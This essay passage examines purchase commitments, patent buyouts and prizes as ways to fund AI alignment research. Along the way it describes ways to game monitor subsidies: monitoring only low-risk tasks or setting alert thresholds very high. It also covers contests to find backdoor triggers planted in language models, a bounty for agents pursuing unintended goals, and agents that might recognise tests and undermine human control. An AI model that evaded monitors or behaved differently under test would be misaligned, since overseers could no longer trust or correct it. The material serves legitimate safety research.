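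The test leaves children unprotected if their country cannot or will not pay. It may not be worth that risk when the product is already well understood. The same reasoning applies to the price paid to firms. In one calculation by Kremer and colleagues, paying $3.50 was better than paying $2 even if the lower price carried only a 4% risk that the firms would refuse to take part. That percentage depends on what else the donors could have done with the savings.

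Philosophers and economists have also argued over what a co-payment measures. Willingness to pay shows what the buyer wants, which may differ from what the donor is trying to achieve. For example, a country may prefer a less effective vaccine because it is more culturally acceptable, and an AMC will then subsidise that choice. Buyers' and donors' aims could differ greatly for AI safety tools.

Another lesson from the pilot is that politics can favour products close to market. Firms with such products have strong reasons to lobby for an AMC that covers them, and for specifications that shut out rivals. A firm with an early idea has less to gain from lobbying, and politicians prefer targets that let them announce a success while still in office. Once donors have earmarked money for a particular disease, the designers also have less reason to economise. Kremer and colleagues suggest launching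 close and distant targets together, or having several groups design rival AMCs and compete for the funding. An AI company with a monitoring product ready to sell would have the same reasons to lobby as a vaccine firm in late trials.

### Carbon removal

Frontier, a group of corporate buyers, applies the same idea to companies that remove carbon dioxide from the air and store it. It began in 2022 with $925m, according to *How to Start an Advance Market Commitment (AMC)*. It added $915m in June 2026, according to its announcement, *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026). The buyers in the new round include Google and Anthropic, so at least one leading AI developer is already paying into an AMC.

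By October 2026 Frontier had contracted for 1,835,427 tonnes for $679m, or about $370 a tonne, according to Frontier's *Progress*. Suppliers had delivered only 91,837 tonnes, or 5%, partly because some deliveries are not due yet. *Oman’s 44.01 secures $11.7mn carbon-removal offtake deals* (Gulam, 2026), for example, reports that the Omani-founded company 44.01 agreed that month to store 20,932 tonnes between 2028 and 2031 for $11.7m. Frontier also warns that some deliveries may never happen.

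Frontier puts most of its money into offtakes, which are contracts to buy future output at an agreed price and pay on delivery. It also makes smaller purchases, typically of $250,000 to $1.5m, which are effectively push funding because it pays in advance so that young companies can run pilots.

Frontier reports that the field has grown from about a dozen companies in 2022 to hundreds. Its own purchases cannot account for all of that growth, because more than 350 other corporate buyers have together bought almost four million tonnes since then, and several governments have passed laws that create demand.

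In one respect, carbon removal resembles AI safety more closely than vaccines do. A company that buys a tonne of removal cannot tell from its own experience whether the carbon was removed, so it has to rely on measurement. In 2022 there were no independent registries or protocols for permanent removal, and the industry had to build them while the first contracts were running. Under its offtake contracts, Frontier pays only for tonnes that meet all the agreed performance criteria.

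As the fund begins to run down, Frontier wants every deal in the new round to have a clear route to lasting demand, e.g. from regulation or government purchasing. An AMC is supposed to support a product until a market can. If no such market appears, suppliers will stop producing when the subsidy ends.

### Proposals for AI safety

The most specific proposal for an AI safety AMC is one sentence in Delaney's essay on prizes. It suggests committing to buy a set number of devices that would make existing data centres inference-only, able to run finished AI models but not train new ones. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had argued for such retrofits, which would let companies or governments that had agreed to stop training check that the others were complying. *Pulling on AI safety with money* proposed large cash rewards, but it too was inspired by the pneumococcal AMC, according to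 PulseAugur's *AI safety advocates propose prize money to spur innovation*.

The devices belong to a field called compute verification, which develops ways to check how other people use their AI chips. An August 2026 report from IFP, a US think tank, estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on it, and finds that most of the promising methods are not yet working prototypes. It recommends grants, prizes, shared test hardware and a fully verifiable data centre, but not an AMC. *Verification for International AI Governance* gives a more optimistic assessment, concluding that with serious effort, regulation of AI development in data centres could become verifiable within a few years. One of its schemes would require special-purpose hardware in those data centres.

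The existing money and plans are mostly push funding. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* invited grant applications for this kind of hardware and has since closed. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* proposes a three-year programme, costing about $30m, to build a mature prototype and then leave production to industry. Starting with push funding seems right for the research itself, because a small team cannot easily borrow against a purchase promise when a single rack of AI servers can cost more than $3m.

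A purchase commitment could still help at the next stage. Industry has little reason to manufacture verification devices that nobody has promised to buy, and IFP expects that without a dedicated programme they would arrive too late for the data centres now being built. A funder could pay for prototypes with grants while announcing that it will subsidise the first devices to pass an agreed test. The pneumococcal scheme took three years to go from pledge to first tender, which is a long time in AI, so there is a case for starting work on the terms before the prototypes are ready.

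### What a commitment might look like

Suppose a fund sets aside $200m for a device that records whether a server is training a model or only running one. The target is capacity for 50,000 devices a year. A supplier that commits to 10,000 a year can claim a fifth of the fund, or $40m. Developers pay a capped price of $2,000 for each device, and the fund adds $4,000 on each of the supplier's first 10,000 sales, so it pays nothing if no developer buys. After those 10,000 sales, the supplier must keep selling at no more than $2,000 for the rest of a ten-year contract.

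The money would have to be held in escrow, where the donor could not reclaim it. This partly conflicts with Delaney's argument that donors with fast-growing investments should pay later. A supplier without rivals may gain by selling slowly if the escrow grows faster than the supplier discounts future income. A deadline, or a subsidy that shrinks each year, would remove that incentive.

Monitoring software needs different terms, because copying it costs almost nothing and factory capacity is not the constraint. Hold-up is still a serious problem because only a few companies train the most advanced models. A start-up that spends two years fitting a monitor to their systems will have few other customers and little bargaining power. A subsidy could depend on continued use, for example a monthly payment for each system the monitor covers. A supplier paid over several years also has more to lose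 from an exaggerated claim than a prizewinner who has already been paid.

Advance market commitments suit theory much less well. Once a theorist publishes a result, anyone can use it for free. This is an extreme form of hold-up, and a subsidy on each purchase cannot fix it because nobody needs to buy anything. A fund could instead pay whenever a developer trained a model with a method such as Hudson's. Somebody would have to inspect the training run to confirm that the method was used, and much of the credit would belong to the engineers who got it to work.

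Even for software and hardware, the co-payment is a weaker test than it is for vaccines. A health ministry wants its vaccine to prevent disease. An AI developer will pay for a monitor that stops an agent from deleting customers' files, but it gains less from one that catches rare behaviour that would mostly harm outsiders. It may even prefer a monitor that seldom interrupts its staff. Its payment therefore shows that the tool is tolerable to use, and an independent tester has to establish whether it works. If the law required adoption, the payment would show even less, perhaps only which product was the cheapest way to comply.

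The tester should not depend on the developer's goodwill either. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* argues from Enron's collapse that financial dependence undermines oversight, and proposes that AI companies pay into a common assessment fund. Developers could fund testing this way but make their co-payments for tools individually, because a developer that paid the same amount whichever tool it adopted wouldn't show which tools it finds useful.

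### Gaming the count

The subsidy gives suppliers and developers a shared reason to exaggerate use. In the hardware example, a supplier could secretly refund the developer's $2,000 and still collect $4,000 from the fund. Both would gain even if the developer never used the device. A developer that owned the supplier would not need the refund. The fund would have to exclude sales between related companies and have the right to audit payments between unrelated companies, including discounts on other products.

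With software, a developer can inflate the figures without breaking any rule. Suppose it runs a million AI tasks a day, of which 950,000 answer routine customer questions and 50,000 change the company's own code. A monitor that reads only the routine answers covers 95% of tasks but misses the code changes, which carry most of the risk. The developer could also monitor everything but set the alarm threshold so high that staff almost never have to respond. A better contract would name the high-risk systems in advance and pay only for monitoring those. Testers could also stage misbehaviour at unannounced times, and the funder could reduce the payment if the monitor missed it or nobody acted on the alert.

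Hardware also has to withstand deliberate tampering. IFP points out that any agreement that needs verification gives both sides strong incentives to cheat, and it proposes a contest to find the weaknesses. Teams would run real AI workloads on small clusters under mock agreements, and could win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or for proving that another team had broken one. An AMC could subsidize only hardware that survives such a contest, and repeat the contest during the contract as people find new ways to cheat.

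## Patent buyouts: pricing a finished result

In a patent buyout, the buyer makes a single payment for the patent instead of subsidizing each sale as an AMC does, usually so that anyone can use the invention for free. The buyer can examine a finished invention, so nobody has to write a specification years ahead. But somebody has to set a price after the inventor has spent the research money, and the inventor may be the only person who knows what the invention is worth.

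### Daguerre's secret and Whitney's gin

By 1837 Louis Daguerre had a practical way of making photographs. He offered the instructions to a single buyer for 200,000 francs, or to a few hundred subscribers at 1,000 francs each, but nobody bought them, according to Michael Kremer's *Patent Buyouts* (1998). François Arago, a politician and member of the Academy of Sciences, then urged the French government to buy the method. It did so in 1839 and made it free everywhere except England, where Daguerre's patent stayed in force.

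France mostly bought a secret from Daguerre, although Kremer describes the deal as the purchase of a patent. The minister who proposed it told the deputies that no patent could protect the method, since anyone who learned it could use it (Duchatel, *Bill Presented to the Chamber of Deputies, France*). Daguerre handed over a sealed description, and a member of the Chamber, almost certainly Arago, tested the process in confidence and vouched that the description was complete. This allowed the deputies to vote on an invention whose details they had not seen.

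The price came from bargaining. Daguerre and the son of his late partner, Nicéphore Niépce, had asked for 200,000 francs. Daguerre's *History and Practice of Photogenic Drawing* gives the terms they accepted, which were pensions totaling 10,000 francs a year, half of which would pass to their widows. That equals 5% annual interest on the sum they wanted, except that the payments would end when the pensioners and their widows died.

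Eli Whitney had a patent on his cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from the seeds, but it did him little good, because any blacksmith could copy the machine and juries in Georgia sided with the planters who used the copies. In December 1801 Whitney and his partner offered to sell South Carolina the rights for that state for $100,000. The legislature agreed to pay $50,000, with $20,000 at once and the rest in three yearly instalments. Olmsted's *Memoir of Eli Whitney, Esq* prints a letter in which Whitney complained of getting "but a song" for the machine, though the money would at least clear the partners' debts.

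A year later the legislature annulled the contract, withheld the remaining $30,000 and sued for the $20,000 it had already paid. It said it doubted the patent and that the partners had broken the contract. Kremer calls these pretexts flimsy and adds that the state had Whitney arrested before the 1804 legislature reversed the decision. North Carolina treated him better. For five years it taxed every saw used in ginning cotton and passed on the proceeds, so his income grew with the use of the gin, much as a supplier's does under an AMC.

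Kremer concludes that governments are more likely to cheat an inventor once the invention exists than to be bribed into buying useless patents. The first danger is real, but two cases cannot show which is greater, and the purchase of a useless patent would probably not become famous. He also thinks it plausible that the buyouts helped both inventions spread and improve, though he admits that nobody knows what would have happened without them. The cotton gin is weak evidence for this claim, because Whitney's own letter describes its use in South Carolina as "amazingly extensive" before the state had paid him anything.

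Photography is a better example. Within months Daguerre's manual appeared in a dozen languages, and other inventors soon improved the chemistry and the lenses. Yet Daguerre's free process may have crowded out a good rival. William Fox Talbot patented a different method in England in 1841 and charged high fees for it, and photographers abandoned it. Twenty years later, the dominant process made prints from negatives, as Talbot's had.

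### Kremer's auction

Kremer proposed basing the price on sealed bids for the patent from the inventor's competitors, so that neither officials nor inventors could set it themselves. The government uses the bids to estimate the patent's private value, meaning the profit it would bring an owner, and offers the inventor that value times a fixed markup, M. The inventor can refuse the offer and keep the patent.

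If the inventor accepts, the government usually releases the invention to the public. But it sells a small, randomly chosen share of the patents to the highest bidder. Without these sales, bidders would never have to pay and would have no reason to bid carefully. The winner pays the second-highest bid, so a firm does best by bidding what it thinks the patent is worth. If it bids more, it may have to buy at a loss, and if it bids less, it may miss a patent it could have bought for less than that value.

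The markup covers benefits that a patent owner cannot charge for, such as help to other researchers. Kremer estimates from studies of research spending that society's return is at least twice the inventor's. Ending monopoly prices would raise the ratio to 2.5. If a quarter of research duplicates existing products, the ratio for original work is about 3.33. He usually assumes a ratio of two, which seems wise because the one-quarter figure is a guess.

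Bidders also have to allow for what the inventor knows. Suppose the inventor knows the patent's exact value, while bidders know only that it lies between L and U, with every value equally likely. If a bid of B leads to a sale, the inventor must have accepted an offer of M × B, so the patent is worth no more than that. The right bid is the average value of the patents whose owners would sell, which is halfway between L and M × B, or between L and U if M × B is higher than U. For M below 2, this gives:

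B = min((L + U)/2, L/(2 − M))

Let L be $10m and U be $50m. With no markup (M = 1), the bid is $10m and the government offers the same, so only an inventor whose patent is worth exactly $10m sells. With M = 1.5, the bid is $20m and the government offers $30m. Half the inventors accept, and their patents are worth $20m on average, as the bidders expected. With M = 2, the second term no longer applies. The bid is $30m, the average of the whole range, and the government offers $60m, so every inventor sells.

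At M = 1.5, the inventors with the best patents refuse, so the public gets free use of only the less valuable half. At M = 2, the public gets free use of all the patents, but the government pays $60m whether a patent is worth $10m or $50m. The auction can reward only the quality that outsiders can see. This is one reason Kremer recommends starting with medicines, since bidders can learn a good deal about a drug from the trials that regulators require. Medicines also suit buyouts because a single patent often covers a whole drug and many firms could manufacture it.

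### Bribes, bundles and sales figures

An inventor has a reason to bribe bidders to bid high. Suppose a patent is worth $50m, the government offers twice the third-highest bid, and it sells one patent in twenty to the highest bidder. If three bribed firms each bid $100m, the offer rises from $100m to $200m. The winner has a one-in-twenty chance of paying $100m for a $50m patent, an expected loss of $2.5m, which the inventor can easily cover. Using the third-highest bid at least forces the inventor to bribe three firms instead of one, which makes it more likely that someone will reveal the scheme.

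Kremer suggests other defences against collusion. If the government suspected a firm of inflating its bid, it could cut the markup and make the firm buy the patent at the price it bid. It could also ban inventors from buying their patents back. Kremer admits that secret side payments would be hard to stop, but argues that some collusion may be tolerable because ordinary patents already pay inventors too little.

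Patents that work together cause a different problem. Suppose two inventions are worth $10m each alone and $100m together. Once one is free, the other is worth $90m to its owner. If bidders expect the government to release both, they will bid about $90m for each, and at M = 2 the government will pay $360m for a pair worth $200m to society. Inventors could exploit this by splitting one invention into several patents. Kremer proposes buying such patents together. Joint purchase would matter for alignment, where a monitor may be of little use without a test that shows what it misses.

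A buyer could also wait to see how well the invention sells before setting a price. Galasso, Mitchell and Virag (2014), in *Market Outcomes and Dynamic Patent Buyouts*, show how to do this even if only the inventor knows the invention's value at first. Suppose a product costs almost nothing to supply, and 1,000 customers take it when it is free but 900 buy it at $10. If demand follows a straight line, each extra dollar drives away ten customers, and nobody would pay $100. The product's total value to customers is then half of 1,000 × $100, or $50,000. A monopolist would earn the most by charging $50 and selling 500 copies, but would make only $25,000.

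The same approach works for many smooth demand curves, and the test prices can stay close to cost, so few customers lose out during the test. But small price changes reveal little if sales also fluctuate for other reasons, and the method may fail if demand grows too fast. Inventors can also cheat, for example by reporting a high price while giving customers secret discounts. Galasso and colleagues prove that if such cheating is costly, a suitably timed buyout still does better than a patent of any given length. A buyer that can vary the price again after the purchase can catch the cheating even if cheating costs the inventor nothing.

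### Selling an idea that the buyer has not seen

Kremer says his auction would not suit industries with too few bidders or with inventions that patents protect poorly. Alignment probably has both problems. So few companies train the most advanced models that three independent bids might be hard to get. Many alignment results, such as Hudson's, appear in a paper or as free code, so a developer doesn't need to buy them.

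A patent lets a bidder study an invention without gaining the right to use it. Without a patent, the seller faces Arrow's disclosure paradox. *Conditional Recall* (2025) illustrates it with a US agent in the Soviet Union who wants to sell a list of other agents' names. The KGB won't pay until it has checked the names, and once it has them it has no reason to pay. An alignment researcher who showed an unpublished method to five developers so they could bid would face much the same problem.

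France got round the paradox with an expert both sides trusted. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing the expert with AI agents that negotiate inside secure hardware, which keeps data hidden even from the people running it. The seller's agent reveals the idea and the buyer's agent assesses it. If they agree on a price, the system releases the idea and the payment together; otherwise it deletes everything. In the paper's model, an idea worth $10m with the buyer's help and $4m without it would sell for $7m, because the two sides split the $6m gain evenly. Without the hardware, the seller would reveal nothing and keep the $4m.

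This protection works only for secrets worth less than a certain threshold, because hardware providers could collude to steal a more valuable one. The threshold depends on how many providers would have to collude, the chance of catching them and the penalty. A method worth billions to an AI company might well exceed it. Stephenson and colleagues, several of whom work at cryptocurrency firms, open with John Harrison's struggle for the longitude reward. The example doesn't fit well, because secure negotiation could not have shown the Board of Longitude that other people could copy his watch.

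AI agents also do not reliably recognise when they are safe. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten language models play an inventor's agent and used another model to score how much each reply disclosed, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the models were told that the agent was outside secure hardware and 0.45 when they were told it was inside. A simulated security check that confirmed the claim raised the average only to 0.47, and three models disclosed less than they had on the claim alone. When the check failed, all ten disclosed less than they had on the claim alone, and the average fell to 0.09. The unsupported claim therefore raised disclosure more than the confirming check did, though newer models may do better.

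### What developers' bids would measure

Even if bidders could inspect alignment results safely, the random sales would be a problem. When a drug patent goes to the highest bidder, patients may pay a high price, but the drug is still on sale. An AI developer that won a safety method could keep it from competitors, whose models would then be less safe than they could be. The funder could require the winner to share the method, but nobody would bid much for something that rivals would also get.

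The bids would be a bigger problem, because a developer bids what a result is worth to its own business. Suppose one team builds a monitor that catches a rare behaviour which mostly harms outsiders. The monitor is worth $2m to a developer and $50m to the public. Another team finds a training method that makes models slightly easier to steer and much cheaper to train. The method is worth $40m to a developer, but its safety benefit to the public is only $5m. At M = 2, the funder pays $4m for the monitor and $80m for the training method.

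Researchers would soon notice which kind of work pays more. The funder would also make the training method free, so it would be paying extra for a capability spillover and then giving it to every developer. Raising the markup wouldn't help, because it would multiply both payments and one would still be twenty times the other. Kremer's fixed markup works tolerably for medicines because a drug that earns more usually does more good. For alignment results, the link between earnings and benefit is much weaker, and higher earnings may even mean less benefit. A funder could deduct something for the spillover, but only if it could measure it.

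Sales figures have the same flaw, because they also record what developers will pay. They have a second flaw when there are only five customers, because demand then falls in steps as the price rises. A small change in price near zero may lose no customers, in which case it would not show how much any of them would pay.

Developers' bids would still show which tools they would pay for themselves. A funder might look for results that independent experts rate highly and developers bid little for, because nobody else is likely to pay for those. But developers would quickly learn to bid low for anything they wanted the funder to buy and release.

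### Buying out a safety tool

A funder can still make a simpler purchase. Suppose a start-up sells monitoring software to three AI developers, makes $3m a year from it and expects to do so for four more years. A funder could offer $15m for the code and the right of anyone to use it. The funder could estimate a rough minimum price from the start-up's accounts, without an auction, because the start-up would refuse much less than the $12m it expects to earn. The most the funder should pay depends on how many other developers would adopt the tool and how much harm that would prevent. If those developers have refused it because it interrupts their staff, not because of its price, making it free will achieve little.

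The two historical purchases suggest some terms. An independent expert could test the software in confidence before the sale, as Arago did for France. The funder should put the money in escrow before the owner releases any code, because the owner cannot take the code back if the funder withholds payment, as South Carolina did. Upkeep needs separate terms. Kremer points out that a buyout weakens the inventor's incentive to make later improvements that no patent would cover. That matters little for most drugs, but a monitor needs updating whenever the models it watches change. The funder would probably have to pay for that work each year through push funding.

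Kremer also suggested using unclaimed prize money to buy out patents. In the 1990s the Rockefeller Foundation offered $1m for a test for gonorrhoea and chlamydia that was 99% accurate, took less than twenty minutes and cost under 25 cents to make. Kremer proposed that if nobody met these terms by the deadline, the foundation could buy out the patent on a test that came close. An alignment funder could do the same with a tool that narrowly missed a prize target but was still useful.

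Some tools should stay private because publishing their code would help people evade them. A funder would have to pay for these without releasing them, as the US Patent Compensation Board has done for atomic inventions of military value. Companies would release other tools even without a buyout, as Anthropic did with Petri, its automated testing tool. If funders began paying for such releases, other companies might hold their tools back until someone made an offer.

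A free tool can also drive out better ones, as Daguerre's process may have done to Talbot's. If most developers adopt the same free monitor, they will all miss whatever it misses, and a start-up with a better one will struggle to find customers. The funder could buy out two monitors that work in different ways, but would then pay twice for much the same job.

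## Alignment prizes from 2017 to 2026

Alignment funders have tried prizes far more often than purchase commitments or buyouts, though winners have rarely received more than $20,000. Early sponsors mostly asked for ideas about open questions. Later sponsors more often set tasks with a score or a hidden answer. In 2026, the Corrigibility Research Fund began paying for papers researchers had already finished.

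### Prizes for ideas

The AI Alignment Prize began in November 2017. Its organisers, Zvi Mowshowitz, Vladimir Slepnev and Paul Christiano, asked for entries of any length that presented new ideas about alignment and first appeared online during the contest. They had planned to pay a total of $5,000, but more than 40 entries arrived and they raised it to $15,000 for six winners. Scott Garrabrant won first prize for a classification of the ways a measure can stop tracking a goal once somebody optimises for the measure, which later became a paper. The prize ended in early 2019 after four rounds.

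In 2018 Christiano also paid for objections to his own alignment scheme. One commenter received $3,000 for arguing that part of it would be harder than it looked, and another received $2,000 for explaining a constraint that made it less promising. Christiano said the exercise had clarified his thinking. A prize for criticism pays people to catch overclaiming, although critics may exaggerate flaws to win it.

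The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, ran a larger contest in early 2022 on how to get a model to report the information it has when people cannot check its answers. Suppose a model guards a diamond, and a thief takes it and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The model may have detected the theft, while a person watching the video sees nothing wrong. If people train the model on answers that look right to them, it may learn to report what they would believe. Entrants proposed training methods, and ARC looked for a counterexample to each, a plausible story in which the method still produced a model that reported what people would believe.

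ARC offered up to $50,000 per proposal. It received 197 proposals, paid 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and gave 24 other entrants $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Nobody solved the problem. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) describes the contest as "more pedagogical" than ARC's current one, which seems fair, since many people learned from it how the problem works and where the obvious answers fail.

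### The AI Alignment Awards

The AI Alignment Awards, which Open Philanthropy funded, opened in November 2022 with two questions. One was how to prevent or detect goal misgeneralisation, in which a model stays capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. The other was how to make sure a powerful AI system lets people shut it down. Entrants wrote up to 500 words and could attach longer work. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* advertised prizes of up to $100,000 but warned that most would be between $1,000 and $20,000. The organisers received 118 submissions and awarded seven final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, totalling $61,000.

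Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, won the largest prize. He proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, more useful agents will try to prevent or cause their own shutdown in more situations. He then proposed breaking one of those assumptions by training agents to have no preference between earlier and later shutdown. He has since published the theorems in a philosophy journal and, with colleagues, tried the training method on simple agents.

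Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for proving that two sensible requirements conflict. If two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the agent should choose the one with the higher average score. And if one action scores higher than another both when shutdown happens and when it does not, the agent should choose that action, because otherwise it would be giving up some of its score to change the chance of shutdown. An example with four actions shows the problem:

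| Action | Chance of shutdown | Score if shut down | Score if not | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| C | 90% | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| D | 10% | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The agent must prefer A to B, because A scores higher whether or not shutdown happens. It must prefer B to C, because both carry a 90% chance of shutdown and B has the higher average. For the same two reasons, it must prefer C to D and D to A. These preferences are circular, so no agent with coherent preferences can meet both requirements. Anyone proposing a solution to the shutdown problem can now check which requirement it gives up.

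The contest probably did not prompt its most widely used winning work. Ethan Perez of Anthropic and three colleagues won $6,000 for using language models to write 154 sets of test questions, which showed, for example, that larger models more often repeat a user's opinion back to them. Their paper came out within a month of the contest's announcement, so they must have done most of the work already. Perez had advised the organisers, who therefore split the money among the other three.

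The judges often rewarded understanding more than results. John Wentworth, one of the judges, did not find a proposal that won $11,000 especially promising, but he praised its author's grasp of the problem. An early version of the rules gave a quarter of the marks for explaining a proposal's limitations. That is an easy way to discourage overclaiming, since entrants who hide weaknesses lose marks.

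### Did the contest put off working researchers?

Several researchers criticised the AI Alignment Awards as soon as they opened. One commenter on *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* counted only one first-author paper at a top machine-learning conference among the four judges. Sam Bowman, who was helping with another contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, expected that established researchers would think the combination of large sums, subjective criteria and judges from a small community looked "pretty fishy". Koen Holtman, who has written several papers on corrigibility, objected that a contest for 500-word entries, judged first by students, was an essay contest, and that calling it a research contest might offend actual researchers.

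The organisers replied that they mainly wanted to find promising newcomers rather than reach established researchers, and that they had chosen judges who had thought hard about these two problems. They agreed that precise criteria and a more diverse panel would be better, all else being equal, but said nobody had yet defined the problems well enough to grade entries precisely.

The results give both sides some support. Some professionals did enter, including Thornley and the Anthropic team. But the money gave a busy researcher little reason to enter. The final prizes totaled $61,000 for 118 submissions, an average of about $520 per entry. ARC's contest on latent knowledge paid about $1,400 per proposal, which is still poor pay for several weeks of work. Newcomers who want to get noticed may enter anyway, and so may people who already have a finished paper.

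Open Philanthropy later offered much more for essays. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists first prizes of $50,000, second prizes of $37,500 and third prizes of $25,000. The judges looked for essays that changed their beliefs about AI risk, though they did not endorse all of the winners' conclusions. According to *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, entries had to first appear between September 2022 and May 2023. The contest opened in March 2023, so it also rewarded essays published months earlier. In a predecessor to the contest, the philanthropic Future Fund offered prizes of up to $1.5m, but the offer ended within weeks when its funder, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, collapsed.

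### Tests and benchmarks

The Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022 and 2023 had a narrower target, tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Such tasks might reveal faults that worsen as models grow. The organisers set aside $250,000, including a top prize of $100,000, but no entry met the standard for the top two tiers, so they paid only eleven third prizes of $5,000 each. Google researchers then tried the eleven tasks on much larger models and found that performance on six of them fell at first and then recovered as model size increased. Unlike most of the essays, the winning entries made claims definite enough for other people to test and partly overturn.

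SafeBench, a Center for AI Safety contest that ended in 2025, paid $250,000 for eight benchmarks, with three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000. One of the top winners, Cybench, tests whether AI agents can complete hacking exercises, and Anthropic has used it to assess new models. Developers can use a benchmark as soon as it is published, which makes it more useful than most essays. But someone who wants a model that hacks well can also use a test of hacking ability to train it.

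In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research offered a bounty for examples of AI agents pursuing unintended goals. Each entrant submitted a prompt and a sealed software environment. Palisade ran an agent on OpenAI's o3 model in each environment, used a second model to search the logs for real misbehaviour, and then examined the cases by hand. Nine of 295 submissions won. The rules excluded implausible scenarios, such as one in which an AI deletes calendar entries it can't access. Palisade could reject examples that didn't reproduce because it ran the entries itself, and the sealed environments reduced the danger of the experiments.

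### Contests with a hidden answer

A sponsor can make judging much easier by planting the answer. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hid four "trojans" in an image-recognition network that each made it misclassify pictures containing a particular ordinary feature. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* offered co-authorship of the final report and $1,000 per trojan, split among everyone who identified it. Two teams found all four, two found three, and one found one. The sponsor got a direct comparison of five methods for finding hidden faults for at most $4,000 in prizes.

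Jane Street, a trading firm, ran a much harder version in February 2026. It trained a backdoor into each of three language models, so that a secret trigger would make the model behave very differently, and added a smaller model for practice. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel advertised the contest, and the firm set aside $50,000 for the best attempts and write-ups. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* gives the firm's results. About 15 people found the practice trigger, and three worked out the trigger and behaviour of the first main model, but nobody fully identified the other two.

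An answer key can be imprecise even when the organizer planted the answer. Jane Street trained a practice backdoor that made the model recite the golden ratio when given the first 15 digits of pi, but found that it often fired on any mention of pi. An entrant who reported the broader trigger would have described the model more accurately than the answer key did.

The contest was expensive for both sides. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* puts the training at an apparent 20,000 GPU hours, which would cost $40,000 at $2 an hour, nearly as much as the prize money. Entrants had full access to the weights of the three main models, but each had 671 billion parameters, and *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* points out that an ordinary user couldn't run a model that size at full precision. Jane Street's remote access helped, but people with their own large computers still had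 an advantage. The firm may also have hoped to recruit from the contest. In *Can you reverse engineer our neural network*, it had told readers that anyone who solved an earlier puzzle had a decent chance of fitting in there.

The failures are probably the most informative part of the result for alignment. A developer checking whether its model has hidden dangerous behaviour faces a harder version of the same search, because it doesn't know whether there is anything to find. If dozens of motivated people can miss a trigger they know exists, a clean audit of a large model should offer little reassurance.

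### ARC's contest with a numerical score

ARC's current contest opened in June 2026 with at least $100,000 in prizes. Each entry is an algorithm that receives the weights of a random neural network, 256 units wide with eight hidden layers, and estimates the network's average output on inputs drawn from a normal distribution. The algorithm with the lowest mean squared error within a limit on computation wins.

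The obvious way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs and average the results. If the output has variance σ² and the algorithm tries N inputs, the expected squared error is σ²/N, so cutting the error to a hundredth takes a hundred times as much computation. A "white-box" method works from the weights instead. For a single unit that outputs wx when that is positive and zero otherwise, where x comes from a standard bell curve, the average output is exactly |w|/√(2π), or about 0.8 when w is 2. In a deep network, the values that reach the later layers no longer follow a simple bell curve, so the formula becomes an approximation and its errors build up. ARC's methods beat sampling when the network is very wide but break down as it gets deeper.

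The link to alignment is indirect. Hilton and colleagues want to learn whether a highly intelligent system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. Testing it on many inputs may fail if it recognises the tests, whereas a method that works from the weights might not need to trick it. But the contest uses random, untrained networks. ARC hopes to solve this easier case first and then adapt the method to each step of training. A winning entry will clearly improve on the contest problem, but the importance of that problem depends on whether ARC's plan works.

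ARC will also award a prize for its favourite algorithmic idea in a technical report, so part of the money depends on judgement. The score is also open to cheating. ARC warns that its tool for counting computation is "definitely hackable", for example by changing the counts held in memory. Contestants may use language models freely and need not understand the code they submit, so they could enter a cheating program without realising it, though the rules would still hold them responsible.

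### The Corrigibility Research Fund

The Corrigibility Research Fund, which gave Hudson the largest prize it has made public, promised at least $200,000 for 2026, about half in grants and half in retroactive prizes. Peter McCluskey, a long-standing donor to alignment work, supplied the money. Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit, houses the fund and has the final say on each payment. In practice Harms, a volunteer, makes the decisions alone, and he says in *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* that he has not made grants before. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and bars his colleagues there, his family and himself from receiving grants or prizes.

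Researchers don't have to apply for a prize. Harms watches research forums and preprints, and accepts suggestions by email. Having no application avoids most of the wasted effort of a contest, because a researcher who wins nothing still has a paper that was worth writing for other reasons. The plan was to pay $40,000 in September and at least $60,000 in December. The September awards somewhat exceeded the plan, and Harms hopes to exceed the December figure too.

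The same work can win more than once, including in later years. This lets the fund pay a little for a promising result and more if it holds up, so the author has less reason to oversell it at the start. It also helps a judge correct mistakes. Harms admits to missing Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* when it came out in October 2025. The fund had originally promised prizes for work done in 2026, so Harms had to widen the rules to reward it.

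That date also means the prize cannot have prompted the paper. A retroactive prize can encourage new work only if researchers expect more prizes to follow. Harms wants the awards to become "regular, predictable, and large", but he concedes that the first ones were more ad hoc than he would have liked, and the fund has no guaranteed future. He also passed over well-known contributors such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Nate Soares to favour people who had not already "made it". This makes a small budget go further, but the award then depends partly on who did the work, so a researcher who expects to become well known can't count on being paid for later results.

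The fund would like investors to pay researchers before prizes are awarded, in exchange for the winnings. If a researcher has a one-in-four chance of winning $20,000 next year, an investor might pay a little under $5,000 now for the right to any winnings. The researcher could use that money for rent. Such deals would need investors who can judge research about as well as Harms does, and prizes large enough to justify the effort.

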